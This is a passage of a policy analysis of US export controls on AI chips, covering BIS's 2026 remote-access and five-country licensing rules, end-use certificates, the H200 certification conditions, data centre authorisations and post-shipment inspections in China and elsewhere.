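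For a developer in a hurry, the limit is still a serious constraint. With 760 H100s running at their peak rate, 10^25 operations would take about five months, and 10^26 would take more than four years. The developer could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, but large training runs work poorly on scattered clusters. Running a finished model is easier to divide among operators, which may be one reason SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training to China and run their models overseas.

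### Recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. BIS exempted them on the grounds that they "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent thousands of chips in Malaysia to recommend products to its customers.

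However, the same chips can train a language model at night. Usage data can probably show an operator that a customer is training a model, but recommender systems need training too. The operator can't verify what kind of model it is without seeing the customer's code and data, a limit that Heim and colleagues accepted. In practice, operators will probably rely on a signed statement from the customer, backed up by whatever they can infer from its traffic. The exclusion makes the rule less burdensome for ordinary businesses, but it is also the obvious thing for a dishonest customer to claim.

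### When the operator needs its own licence

Foreign operators used to deal with American chip controls mostly through their suppliers, which questioned them and applied for the licences. Under § 744.24, an operator may itself have to apply to BIS for a licence.

Suppose the Malaysian operator rents 300 H100s to a Chinese customer, for a total of 4,740,000 TPP, and the customer then asks for 800. BIS would treat renting out 800 as an in-country transfer even though no chip moves, because the operator would be putting its chips to a use that the rule controls. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, needs a licence first, even if they took no part in the original export. Buying second-hand servers therefore doesn't avoid the requirement.

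A change in a customer's ownership could have the same effect. If a Chinese company buys a Thai firm that already rents 800 chips, the Thai firm then has a Chinese ultimate parent. On a natural reading of the rule, the operator now needs a licence, even though it may first learn of the takeover from news reports.

The operator's continuing duties are therefore to:

- establish where each customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and who owns or controls the customer;
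- keep a running total of the TPP available to covered customers, including at linked sites;
- obtain a licence before a new contract or an expansion takes that total over the threshold;
- obtain a licence for any service that was already above the threshold when the rule came out.

For these existing services, § 744.24(b)(3) gives the operator 90 days from the effective date, which AIAIAI.FYI calculates as February 17, 2027. The operator must have the licence by then, so an application that is still waiting on a BIS desk will not be enough. BIS will review applications case by case, which tells an operator little about its chances. (Chips already in transit on November 19 have a separate 30-day allowance, subject to conditions.)

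An operator that misses the deadline and continues the service will "face future export restrictions". This penalty is unusual, since an ordinary breach of the EAR leads to fines or prosecution. BIS probably chose it because an operator that keeps serving an old customer is not exporting or transferring anything, which leaves no new transaction to license. BIS can still deny the operator more chips. That may deter a company that has to replace its hardware every few years more than a fine from a foreign government would.

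### Licences for five countries

The second main part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement also covers transfers within those countries. The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

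This licence requirement has no threshold and applies whoever the final customer is. An exporter must apply for a licence even to supply the Malaysian operator with a single eight-chip server for a local hospital. An operator in Japan could buy the same server without an export licence, unless it planned to serve covered customers on a large scale.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this part of the rule if the shipments are reported. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly, and Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must make them. An American cloud company can thus fill a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor must obtain. The American company still needs a licence under § 744.24 if it serves covered customers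 above the threshold.

The exemption has a defensible rationale. If chips go missing from an American company's data centre, the US government can question and penalise the parent company at home, which it can't easily do with a Malaysian one. But the risk of diversion also depends on how carefully an operator checks its customers. The exemption ignores this, so a Malaysian operator needs a licence even if it checks its customers more carefully than an exempt American one. A local company could reasonably suspect that the rule protects American market share as well as American security, and that suspicion would affect whether it regards the rule as legitimate.

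The rule does not require host states to pass laws or inspect data centres, but BIS will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion". It may impose import restrictions and new licence requirements on such a country, or downgrade its status in the US export control system. It may also put the foreign companies and individuals involved on the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to them. A government that wants to avoid these measures has to police its data centres to a standard that the United States sets and can change. Some of the five governments' reactions have concerned their lack of a say in that standard.

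The rule quickly disrupted business. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled by December 4. Nvidia had reportedly told its partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks had put related loans on hold. The total combines delays and cancellations, and after two weeks many companies may just have been waiting for legal advice. Still, the disruption suggests that suppliers and lenders stop dealing with a recipient well before BIS penalises anyone.

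### Who shares in the obligation

By the four questions set out earlier, this is one of the purest supplier-imposed obligations in the chip controls. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which surprised even specialists. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen "a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the 132-page rule without prior notice and comment. Comments close on January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

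Only the United States enforces the rule. An operator answers to BIS for its licence and needs American permission for its next shipment. The rule doesn't let a host state substitute its own customer checks for those that BIS requires, even if the host state's checks are stricter.

Most of the information goes to BIS, in licence applications and the monthly reports. BIS could help operators a great deal by publishing a list of companies it knows to have a parent in a covered country, or by warning them about particular front companies, but its summary of the rule mentions neither. Each operator has to investigate ownership itself, and two operators may reach different conclusions about the same customer.

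The United States gives recipients little in return. Rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, gave them more legal certainty than new freedom. BIS has not committed to a time limit for licences or an assured supply of chips. Data centres inside the United States do not face the same duty, because § 744.24 applies only to exports, reexports and transfers abroad. The closest thing to a bargain is the exemption from the five-country requirement in exchange for monthly reports, but only American companies qualify.

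Cloud customers have the least influence. A Chinese customer must disclose its ownership to an operator that may then have to turn it away, and it has no part in the licence application. Its government may also object if it cooperates. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on November 17, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports. If these included a ban on answering American compliance questions, an operator could lose a customer without learning whether the rule covered that customer.

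### Were earlier rentals legal?

Operators also face a dispute over the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave D:5 companies remote access. Morrison Foerster describe the rule's assertions about these projects as "significant but contestable". According to Wiley Rein, whose account of the earlier law favours the operators, US export controls did not bar a data centre from providing remote access to a place where exporting the chips themselves would have required a licence.

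BIS now describes the 2023 requirement as covering chips exported "for" companies headquartered in a D:5 country. If an operator ordered 2,000 chips to fill a contract with one Chinese tenant, and the tenant chose the hardware and rented all of it, BIS could argue that the exporter had supplied the chips for that tenant. The argument is much weaker if the operator bought chips for the general market and later rented some of them to a Chinese company. According to the 2009 and 2014 opinions, such an operator was selling a service outside the EAR.

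If the original shipment was a violation, an operator that now learns of this could breach General Prohibition 10 simply by keeping the servers running. The May guidance gives bona fide operators a reprieve, but only until further notice. An operator deciding whether to apply for a licence by February also has to consider that applying means describing its earlier business to the agency that may penalise it.

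This is a poor way to encourage disclosure. An operator that relied on BIS's published opinions has good reason to feel that the rules changed after the fact. An amnesty for those who apply in time would probably bring in more information than a threat. The argument against an amnesty is that some operators knew they were helping customers get around the chip controls and would escape any penalty.

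### BIS's authority and the Remote Access Security Act

Lawyers had doubted whether BIS could control remote access at all. Before the rule came out, the technology site Gear Live reported the objection that BIS regulates the movement of goods and that a remote login is not a shipment. It cited an attorney who said it was widely acknowledged that the Commerce Department had traditionally regulated goods in transit rather than access to them.

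The drafting of § 744.24 partly answers this objection. Because the licence requirement applies to exports and transfers of chips, BIS can say that it is restricting shipments by end use, as it has long done. That defence is strong when an exporter sends new chips to a data centre with a large Chinese tenant. It is weaker when an operator takes on a new tenant years later, because BIS must then treat a change in who logs in as a transfer of the chip. It is weakest for services that began before the rule, because BIS can't point to any new transfer.

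The Remote Access Security Act, a bill from Representative Mike Lawler, would largely settle the matter by giving BIS explicit authority to control remote access to items under export control. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, supported the bill and later welcomed the November rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

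The bill's timing was odd because, in the same month, the government reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200, a more capable successor to the H100, to China itself. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, described the two developments as mixed signals. An operator in Malaysia might well ask why it is more dangerous for a Chinese company to rent a chip from it than to own a similar one in Shanghai. Egan and Heim thought renting was safer. The usual reply is that sales to China also need a licence, with conditions, whereas renting had needed neither.

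According to Gear Live, the Senate had not yet voted on its version of the bill in the summer of 2026. If it became law, BIS would no longer need to identify a transfer of chips underlying each rental, and operators would lose their best argument for continuing old contracts without a licence. The bill would not by itself give operators or their governments any more say in the terms.

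## End-use certificates and consignee undertakings

Many of the checks described so far end with the recipient, such as a retailer renting chips or an operator buying servers, signing an end-use certificate. In it, the recipient declares who will use the item, where and for what, and usually promises not to pass it on without permission.

A full certificate names the exporter, the buyer and the final user, describes the goods and their value, gives the address where they will be used, and then sets out the recipient's promises. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), keeps a list of the assurances its members commonly request. Some limit how the goods may be used, for example by ruling out weapons of mass destruction. Others restrict re-export, or require the buyer to confirm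 delivery or let officials see the goods.

The exporter is normally the first to check a certificate, because it is held responsible for what it knew about the buyer. Licensing officials then compare the certificate with their own information and may ask their embassy to make inquiries. Once the goods have arrived, someone has to inspect them in person.

### A company's word and a ministry's stamp

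The American form for private buyers is BIS-711, the "Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser". The consignee states whether it will use the goods itself, build them into a product, resell them in its own country or re-export them, and describes its business and its relationship with the exporter. It certifies that the facts are true to the best of its knowledge, and promises to report any change of plan and not to dispose of the goods in breach of the statement or the EAR. If another company is the purchaser, it also signs.

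The form is better suited to machine tools than to servers. It has no box for renting out computing power, so an operator has to describe that business under "other". The answer may be out of date as soon as the operator takes on a new tenant. The EAR partly address this by treating every representation to BIS as continuing, so whoever made it must report a material change.

The EAR require an End-User Statement from China's Ministry of Commerce for many licensed exports to China worth more than $50,000. The Chinese importer applies to the ministry and passes the statement to the American exporter, who needs it for the licence application. China's Export Control Law of 2020 requires Chinese exporters to submit a certificate from either the foreign end user or a government agency in the end user's country.

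Unlike an exporter in California, a ministry in the importing country can look up who owns the importer, question its managers and punish them under local law if they lied. Its stamp on the certificate also gives American officials a government office to complain to. But a ministry that dislikes the trade can delay it by withholding the certificate, and one that strongly favors the trade may not want to catch an importer breaking the rules. If the customer is a state laboratory, it belongs to the same government as the official who stamps its certificate.

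### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) contains the most elaborate set of end-use promises for AI chips so far. The Bureau previously presumed it would deny licenses to export advanced chips to China. Under the new rule, it reviews applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and if the exporter provides a nine-part certification or commits to submit it before export. Without either, the presumption of denial still applies.

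Nvidia's H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, so it falls well within the first limit. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, barely falls within it.

The lenient policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China must first enter the United States, where the government charges a 25% tariff on them (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

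The table sets out the nine parts of the certification.

| Condition | What the exporter does | Whose conduct it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Chip specifications and number of units already shipped to American customers | Reports them | Exporter |
| No delay to American orders and no diversion of foundry capacity | Certifies this, with data | Exporter and its foundry |
| Exports to China and Macau of at most 50% of the TPP shipped to American customers | Supplies evidence | Exporter |
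| No military, weapons or blacklisted users, including remote ones | Confirms this | Consignee and its customers |
| Know-your-customer procedures against unauthorised remote access | Obtains a description and sends it to BIS | Consignee |
| List of remote users in, or with parents in, eight named countries | Obtains it and sends it to BIS | Consignee and its customers |
| Limits on sharing trained models | Verifies compliance, through the consignee if necessary | Consignee and its customers |
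| Physical security of the site | Describes it | Consignee |
| Testing of every shipment by an independent American laboratory | Confirms this and names the laboratory | Exporter and laboratory |

Five of the nine concern what the recipient or its customers will do, but only the exporter certifies them. BIS's press release, quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026), referred to a Chinese purchaser that "has adopted export compliance procedures, including customer screening". The binding text instead requires the exporter to obtain a description of those procedures and forward it. An exporter that forwards a description of weak procedures has met that condition, and it is up to BIS to notice the weakness.

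The exporter promises far more about prohibited users. It confirms that no military user or company on the Entity List "will be granted remote access to the items", and so predicts how a Chinese data centre will treat customers whom the exporter has never met. A consignee that lied has broken American law too, because the EAR forbid false statements that reach BIS through another person, but BIS can penalise the exporter much more easily.

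The 50% cap is simpler because it depends mostly on the exporter's sales records. The calculation covers the time from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the application date. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send half a million to China, giving China a third of the combined total. The rule's introduction refers to shipments and the binding text to TPP, but the two give the same answer for a single model of chip. The cap limits China's supply relative to America's but doesn't restrict who in China gets the chips.

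The laboratory that tests the H200 chips must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the transaction. It may test a sample from each batch. The test confirms that the chips perform as the exporter described, which guards against the sale of a more powerful chip as an H200.

### Promises that a Chinese cloud company would struggle to keep

Two of the conditions are poorly suited to a Chinese cloud company. One requires a list of intended remote users who are in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. For a company such as Alibaba, that means almost every customer, including future ones. The list will be incomplete unless the company reserves the chips for a few customers it can name in advance.

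The other condition applies to a consignee or end user that rents out computing power. Unless BIS agrees, it must not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application. Alibaba has publicly released the weights of many of its Qwen models. On a literal reading, it could not do so with a model trained on licensed H200s. Outsiders could not easily tell which chips it had used, so compliance depends almost wholly on the company's good faith.

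BIS reserves the right to confirm the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate". It estimated that the rule would bring in 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours to applicants' total paperwork burden, or about 17 minutes for each application. That seems short for an exporter who has to collect a description of a foreign company's customer checks, a list of its remote users and an account of its site security.

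### Many approvals, few deliveries

According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that they include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

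All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former American official, told Reuters it was "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to companies on that list. His figure matches the share of chips that BIS approved for the four companies (272,000, or 31% of the total), but most of the approved chips may never have arrived. Being on the Pentagon's list also does not by itself breach the certification. The rule excludes companies on the separate Entity List and "military end users" as the EAR define them. Whether Tencent is a military end user depends on what it does for the Chinese armed forces, which BIS has to decide from the application and its own intelligence.

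Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China came late and in small numbers. A Commerce Department official told Congress on February 24 that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In May about ten companies had clearance to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* (2026) reported that none had received any. In July testimony quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, still described the exports as "minimal". By August ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent had each received about 10,000. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter to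 October 25 and, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them.

Beijing was the main obstacle. In January it had approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s for three companies, according to a Reuters report cited in *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips* (Edwards, 2026). By May Chinese buyers were backing away after direction from their government (Quartz, 2026). In August the government was allowing imports case by case, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Beijing wanted to support Chinese chipmakers.

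This left the companies facing conflicting demands. BIS would consider H200 exports case by case only if the user was in China or Macau, and still presumed it would refuse exports to a Chinese company's data centre elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. Beijing wanted the chips kept outside the mainland. Hong Kong satisfied both governments, because the EAR treat it as part of China while Chinese customs do not. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s had accumulated there by early November, and this difference in treatment may help to explain why.

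The figures are hard to reconcile. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price of an H200. Nvidia may not have booked most of the chips as sales, or the stockpile estimate, which comes from two unnamed people, may be too high.

So few chips are in use on the mainland that the promises about remote users and model weights have barely been tested, and the absence of reported breaches is weak evidence of compliance. The episode is also weak evidence of how China views the certification. Reuters calls the scheme a licensing agreement negotiated by Washington and Beijing, but BIS wrote the detailed conditions and issued them as a final rule without public comment. Beijing might have resented those conditions, but it would have restricted imports anyway to protect domestic chipmakers.

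### Empty offices

Much of the scrutiny of approved buyers has come from journalists. In November 2026 the New York Times visited the listed address of New Matrix, a 17-month-old company that BIS had approved to assemble H200s into servers, and found an unfinished, empty office in Beijing. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, two of the company's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm on the Entity List. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front. The newspaper had already found no visible presence at the address of another approved company, Maginfra, which analysts link to Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List.

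An empty office doesn't prove diversion, because a young company may have moved. Even if the ownership links are real, they wouldn't necessarily make the certification false, because BIS has suspended its 50% ownership rule. Still, a licensing officer should be able to discover an unstaffed address before approving a sale. A BIS spokesman told the Times that the agency carefully reviews all applications for national security risks.

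The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* offers one possible explanation. Three people with knowledge of the matter said that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. The House committee says that Nvidia asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to supply its Chinese customers, although "possible" leaves open whether they were fronts. If officials are in a hurry, a detailed certification may lengthen the file without leading to a closer review.

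### The certificate in the AI Diffusion Rule

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let each ultimate consignee receive chips totalling up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, if neither its headquarters nor its parent company was in an arms-embargoed country. Before shipping, the exporter would have needed the consignee's certification that it would comply with the terms of this exemption, including the annual limit.

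It made sense to ask the consignee for an undertaking about its total chip purchases because only the consignee can add them up. A distributor in Singapore knows how many chips it has sold to a Malaysian operator but not how many the operator has bought from other distributors. The 2026 cap on sales to China needs no such undertaking because it is based on the exporter's own shipments.

Larger operators could have applied for a standing authorisation in return for broader undertakings. An operator that wanted to operate worldwide would have had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and a group of allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one other country. BIS could have checked these shares against shipping records and the operator's own reports, which would have been far easier than finding out who had downloaded a model.

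### Forged, vague and unchecked

The arms trade has used certificates for much longer, and the record is discouraging. *End-User Certificates* (Bromley and Griffiths, 2010), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), described several cases in which poor control of certificates had let weapons reach embargoed destinations. It called for exporting states to agree on common standards and share more information. Five years later the UN's disarmament research institute was still looking for ways to harmonise certificates, because governments differed over what they should contain, what the terms meant and who should verify them.

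In 2001, the United Nations panel of experts on Liberia, which was under an arms embargo, reported that weapons had arrived there under false Guinean certificates. A year later, it reported that about 200 tonnes of Yugoslav weapons had followed under a false Nigerian certificate. In both cases, an inquiry to the government named on the certificate could have exposed the forgery before any weapons left.

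A genuine government signature does not guarantee that goods will stay with the stated recipient. In 2000 the panel on Angola reported that Zaire, under President Mobutu, had supplied certificates to UNITA, a rebel movement under UN embargo. Asking the Zairean government whether the certificates were authentic would not have revealed the diversion. A ministry's stamp on a certificate for AI chips has the same weakness if the ministry is willing to let the chips go elsewhere.

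The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported on checks of dual-use exports in 2004. *Post-Shipment Verification Provides Limited Assurance That Dual-Use Items Are Being Properly Used* found that American officials visiting foreign buyers often didn't check whether the buyers were following the licence conditions, and that the buyers might not know what the conditions were. The same could easily happen under the January 2026 rule, because the exporter makes the promises and the people running the data centre may never see them.

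This evidence doesn't give a failure rate, because investigators study the certificates that went wrong and nobody counts the ones that buyers honoured. Weapons for a country at war are also an extreme case, since the buyer has no lawful supplier and little to lose. A publicly listed cloud company that will need more chips next year has good reason to keep its word, unlike a company that exists only to make one purchase, but the two companies' certificates look much alike.

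### What a signature is good for

Defenders of certificates argue that a signed statement is useful even when it is false, because it puts a specific lie on record where there would otherwise be only a vague suspicion. A buyer that has promised in writing not to resell its servers can't later claim it didn't know of the restriction. If it breaks the promise, the seller can sue for breach of contract or cut off supplies. A wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act, such as a knowingly false statement to BIS, can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

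The certificate also creates a record of a company's name, address and promises. Officials, rivals and reporters can look into the company, and investigators can later compare what it promised with what it did. The House committee could publish its figures only because exporters had to tell BIS how many chips they wanted to sell and to whom.

How much the threat of punishment deters a signatory depends on where the signatory is. BIS has little hope of bringing the director of a Beijing shell company to trial. It can add the company to the Entity List, but this matters little if the company has already served its purpose. In practice the liability falls on the exporter, which is in the United States and has assets to lose. This encourages exporters to investigate their customers, though it may also encourage them to collect certificates as proof that they asked.

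Recipients face a greater threat of liability where their own government is willing to prosecute. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging they had falsely assured server suppliers that the equipment would go only to authorised end users. The offence carries up to 20 years in prison. The prosecutors were applying Singapore's own law against deception, so they did not need to enforce or support American export controls.

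## Reporting and inspection after delivery

A certificate records what a recipient has promised to do with its chips. To find out what the recipient did with them, the supplying state can require reports, send officials to inspect them, or use technical checks that show roughly where a chip is. Reports depend on the recipient's honesty, and inspections need the host government's permission. Location checks depend on the chip's designer and on whoever runs the equipment.

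So far these methods have missed a lot of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would make up about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. The range is so wide because the rest is inferred smuggling that nobody has caught.

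### What a trusted data centre had to disclose

BIS set its most demanding reporting duties for operators in the Data Center Validated End User (VEU) programme, which it created in October 2024. In return, operators that passed a government review could receive AI chips without a separate licence for each order. Operators could apply from any country for which AI chips needed a licence, except those in Country Group D:5.

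*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024) sets out the terms. An applicant lists its current and potential customers, unless the law forbids it, and describes its dealings with any company on the American blacklists. It also explains who can enter each building and log in to the machines, how it manages its tenants' access, how much computing power each use requires, and how it keeps prohibited suppliers out of its supply chain. A dishonest operator could invent most of this information, but it would be harder to keep it consistent for years while inspectors visit.

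BIS told operators that the host country's government would also need to approach the Commerce and State Departments and give assurances about the safe and secure use of the chips. A committee from four American departments considers those assurances, the country's export controls and the operator's record. So an operator with a clean record could fail because the host government didn't want to negotiate.

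Once approved, the operator must report to BIS every January and July. It states which chips it has, when they arrived, and who received them. It also describes how it is using its computing power, who its customers are, and what they are doing. It must let American officials review its records, on site if they ask. BIS can add conditions based on the risk, such as barring anyone who works for a company on the Entity List or capping the computing power that goes to countries of concern.

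In return, the operator can receive nearly everything on the US control list that a data centre needs, apart from certain military, missile-related and crime-control items. It may move the chips between its own approved sites, but it can't pass them to another company in the same country and needs separate permission to send them abroad.

This is a more genuine exchange than foreign operators get under the November 2026 rule. An operator that dislikes the terms can keep applying for ordinary licences, and BIS promised that a failed application would not bar it from getting them. But BIS wrote the terms without public comment, and it can revise, suspend or revoke an authorisation, which is a risk for anyone building a data centre that depends on licence-free supply. It has used that power in the older VEU programme, which covers companies in China and India. In August 2025 it announced that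 it would withdraw VEU status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China, and it later gave them annual licences instead.

It isn't clear that any operator joined the data centre programme. BIS expected only about ten applications. The AI Diffusion Rule replaced the original version with two new kinds of authorisation after little more than three months. An application that needed assurances from a foreign government would have been hard to finish in that time. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule and has since rescinded it.

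BIS would have to say whether the 2024 version is available again. The answer matters more now than it did in 2024, when a Malaysian operator had no use for the programme because most AI chips could go to Malaysia without a licence. Malaysia is now one of the five countries for which exporters need a licence, so its operators would qualify to apply under the original wording.

### What BIS can do with a report

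A list of tenants is useful only if officials can compare it with other records. Senate investigators tried out BIS's computer systems in August 2024 and described them in *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024). The core systems dated from 2006. Licensing officers could search for only one company at a time, and in some fields a search for "Inc." could miss a company entered as "Incorporated". BIS estimated that modernising the systems would cost $100 million.

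The information BIS receives also has gaps, because chips change hands after the first sale and the original exporter may never find out. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, suggested that BIS use its existing powers to require a notification for every export, reexport and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip. This would give officials a running record of who is supposed to have each chip. Smugglers wouldn't file honest notifications, but officials could at least trace a chip found with an unauthorized holder to the last company that had reported owning it.

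### A dozen officers abroad

An end-use check is a visit in person. The official confirms that the company is genuine, that it received the goods, and that it still has them or can account for them. According to the Senate investigators, BIS then rates the result:

- **Favourable** means that the official detected no violation.
- **Unfavourable** means that BIS identified a violation or that the company gave false information.
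- **Unverified** means that BIS couldn't tell, for instance because it could not find the company.

About a quarter of checks end in one of the two worse ratings. This figure can't be treated as the share of recipients who divert their goods, because BIS has good reason to visit the ones it already suspects, and an unverified result doesn't prove diversion. A favourable rating is also limited evidence, because an official visiting a data centre can count servers and read serial numbers but will learn little about who uses the servers remotely.

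An unfavourable inspection result puts the company on a watch list, and its future licence applications get closer scrutiny. BIS may refuse those applications or blacklist the company, and it sends agents to ask the American exporter what the exporter knew.

The number of officers limits all of this. In 2024 BIS had 11 export control officers in nine countries and an analyst in Canada. In June 2025 the head of BIS said it had 12 officers and asked Congress for enough money to have 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). One officer covers all of South-East Asia and Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*. That territory includes four of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 for their risk of diversion.

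Some countries fall outside every officer's territory. BIS sends pairs of agents there from the United States, and a pair usually completes 25 to 30 checks in a week. These trips have no separate budget line, and each country is visited once every two or three years. A smuggler could buy servers just after one visit and close the business before the next.

The most complete published figures cover checks on possible diversion to Russia. BIS carried out 1,304 of these across 48 countries in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. Travelling two-person teams did 20% of them, which works out at only nine or ten weeks of visits in two years. BIS didn't always focus its checks where exports were growing. Four American chipmakers' exports to Armenia were nearly 12 times as high in 2023 as in 2021, but BIS made only five checks there. It made none in Georgia, although the same companies' combined exports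 to Armenia and Georgia had nearly doubled in 2022.

An audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general found that officers make post-shipment checks on less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year (Commerce OIG, 2026). A low percentage would be tolerable if the officers chose the riskiest shipments and BIS acted on what they found. But the inspector general's audit of Russia-related checks found that BIS lacked detailed procedures for them, and that its staff did not always open an investigative lead after an unfavourable result or complete enforcement action after an unverified one (Commerce OIG, 2026). More officers would give the same staff more results to follow up.

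In its budget submission for the 2026 fiscal year, BIS (2025) requested $239 million for defence-related work, about twice the 2024 amount, and called end-use checks a critical element of that work. For 2027 it wants 40 more officers abroad, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) describes a law that requires BIS to report to Congress every year on end-use checks involving companies on the Entity List and the Military End User List.

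Even 50 officers could visit only where the host government allows it. Singapore has offered to help with checks, but access in China has been disputed for decades.

### The October 2022 ultimatum

China's Ministry of Commerce arranges American end-use checks in China, and during the pandemic it arranged few or none. On October 7, 2022, Matthew Axelrod, then in charge of export enforcement at BIS, announced what would happen to companies whose governments stood in the way:

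1. If the host government had prevented a check for 60 days after BIS requested it, BIS would start the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions to supply a company on this list, and need a signed statement from it before sending goods that require no licence.
2. If another 60 days passed without a check, BIS would start the process of moving the company to the Entity List, where the restrictions are much more severe.

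Under the policy, a Chinese importer that was willing to be inspected could still lose its suppliers because a ministry official hadn't scheduled the visit. This may be hard to defend as fair, but it gave every threatened company a reason to press the ministry to schedule inspections.

BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List on the day of the announcement. In mid-December, about a week after the first 60 days on the list ended for those 31, it removed 25 Chinese organisations, some of which had been listed for longer. It did so because the ministry had cooperated and officials had completed the checks. It removed another 27 in August 2023.

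The timing makes it likely that the threat worked, though other things were changing too. China was easing its pandemic restrictions, but it dropped most of them only in December 2022, when BIS was already finishing the first group of checks. Reopening therefore explains the 2023 removals better than it explains those first checks. Diplomacy probably helped as well. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, and the August 2023 removals came just before the American commerce secretary visited Beijing. BIS decides on removals itself and could have timed that announcement as a courtesy.

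The ministry may also have started with companies that had nothing to hide. Cooperation was incomplete, since BIS added 13 more Chinese companies to the Unverified List in December 2023. A company that passed a check could still be blacklisted for another reason. In December 2022, BIS added Yangtze Memory, a large Chinese chipmaker on the Unverified List, to the Entity List because it thought the company might supply other blacklisted companies.

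BIS applied the same policy in Russia, got no cooperation, and moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List. Russia was already under sweeping sanctions and had almost no legal trade in American technology left to protect, while Chinese companies had a lot to lose. This kind of coercion seems to work only when the recipient still wants the goods.

The policy secured visits, but their number doesn't show that Chinese companies used American goods more honestly afterwards, let alone that anyone in China came to accept BIS's right to inspect.

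China had already agreed in principle to end-use visits, so they did not rest on coercion alone. In April 2004 the US Department of Commerce and China's Ministry of Commerce exchanged letters on how the visits would work. The Chinese ministry would arrange them and send its own officials along. It also issues End-User Statements for larger purchases, so it knows which transactions a visit might concern. The obligation was shared in a modest sense, because China helped write the procedure and carried out part of it.

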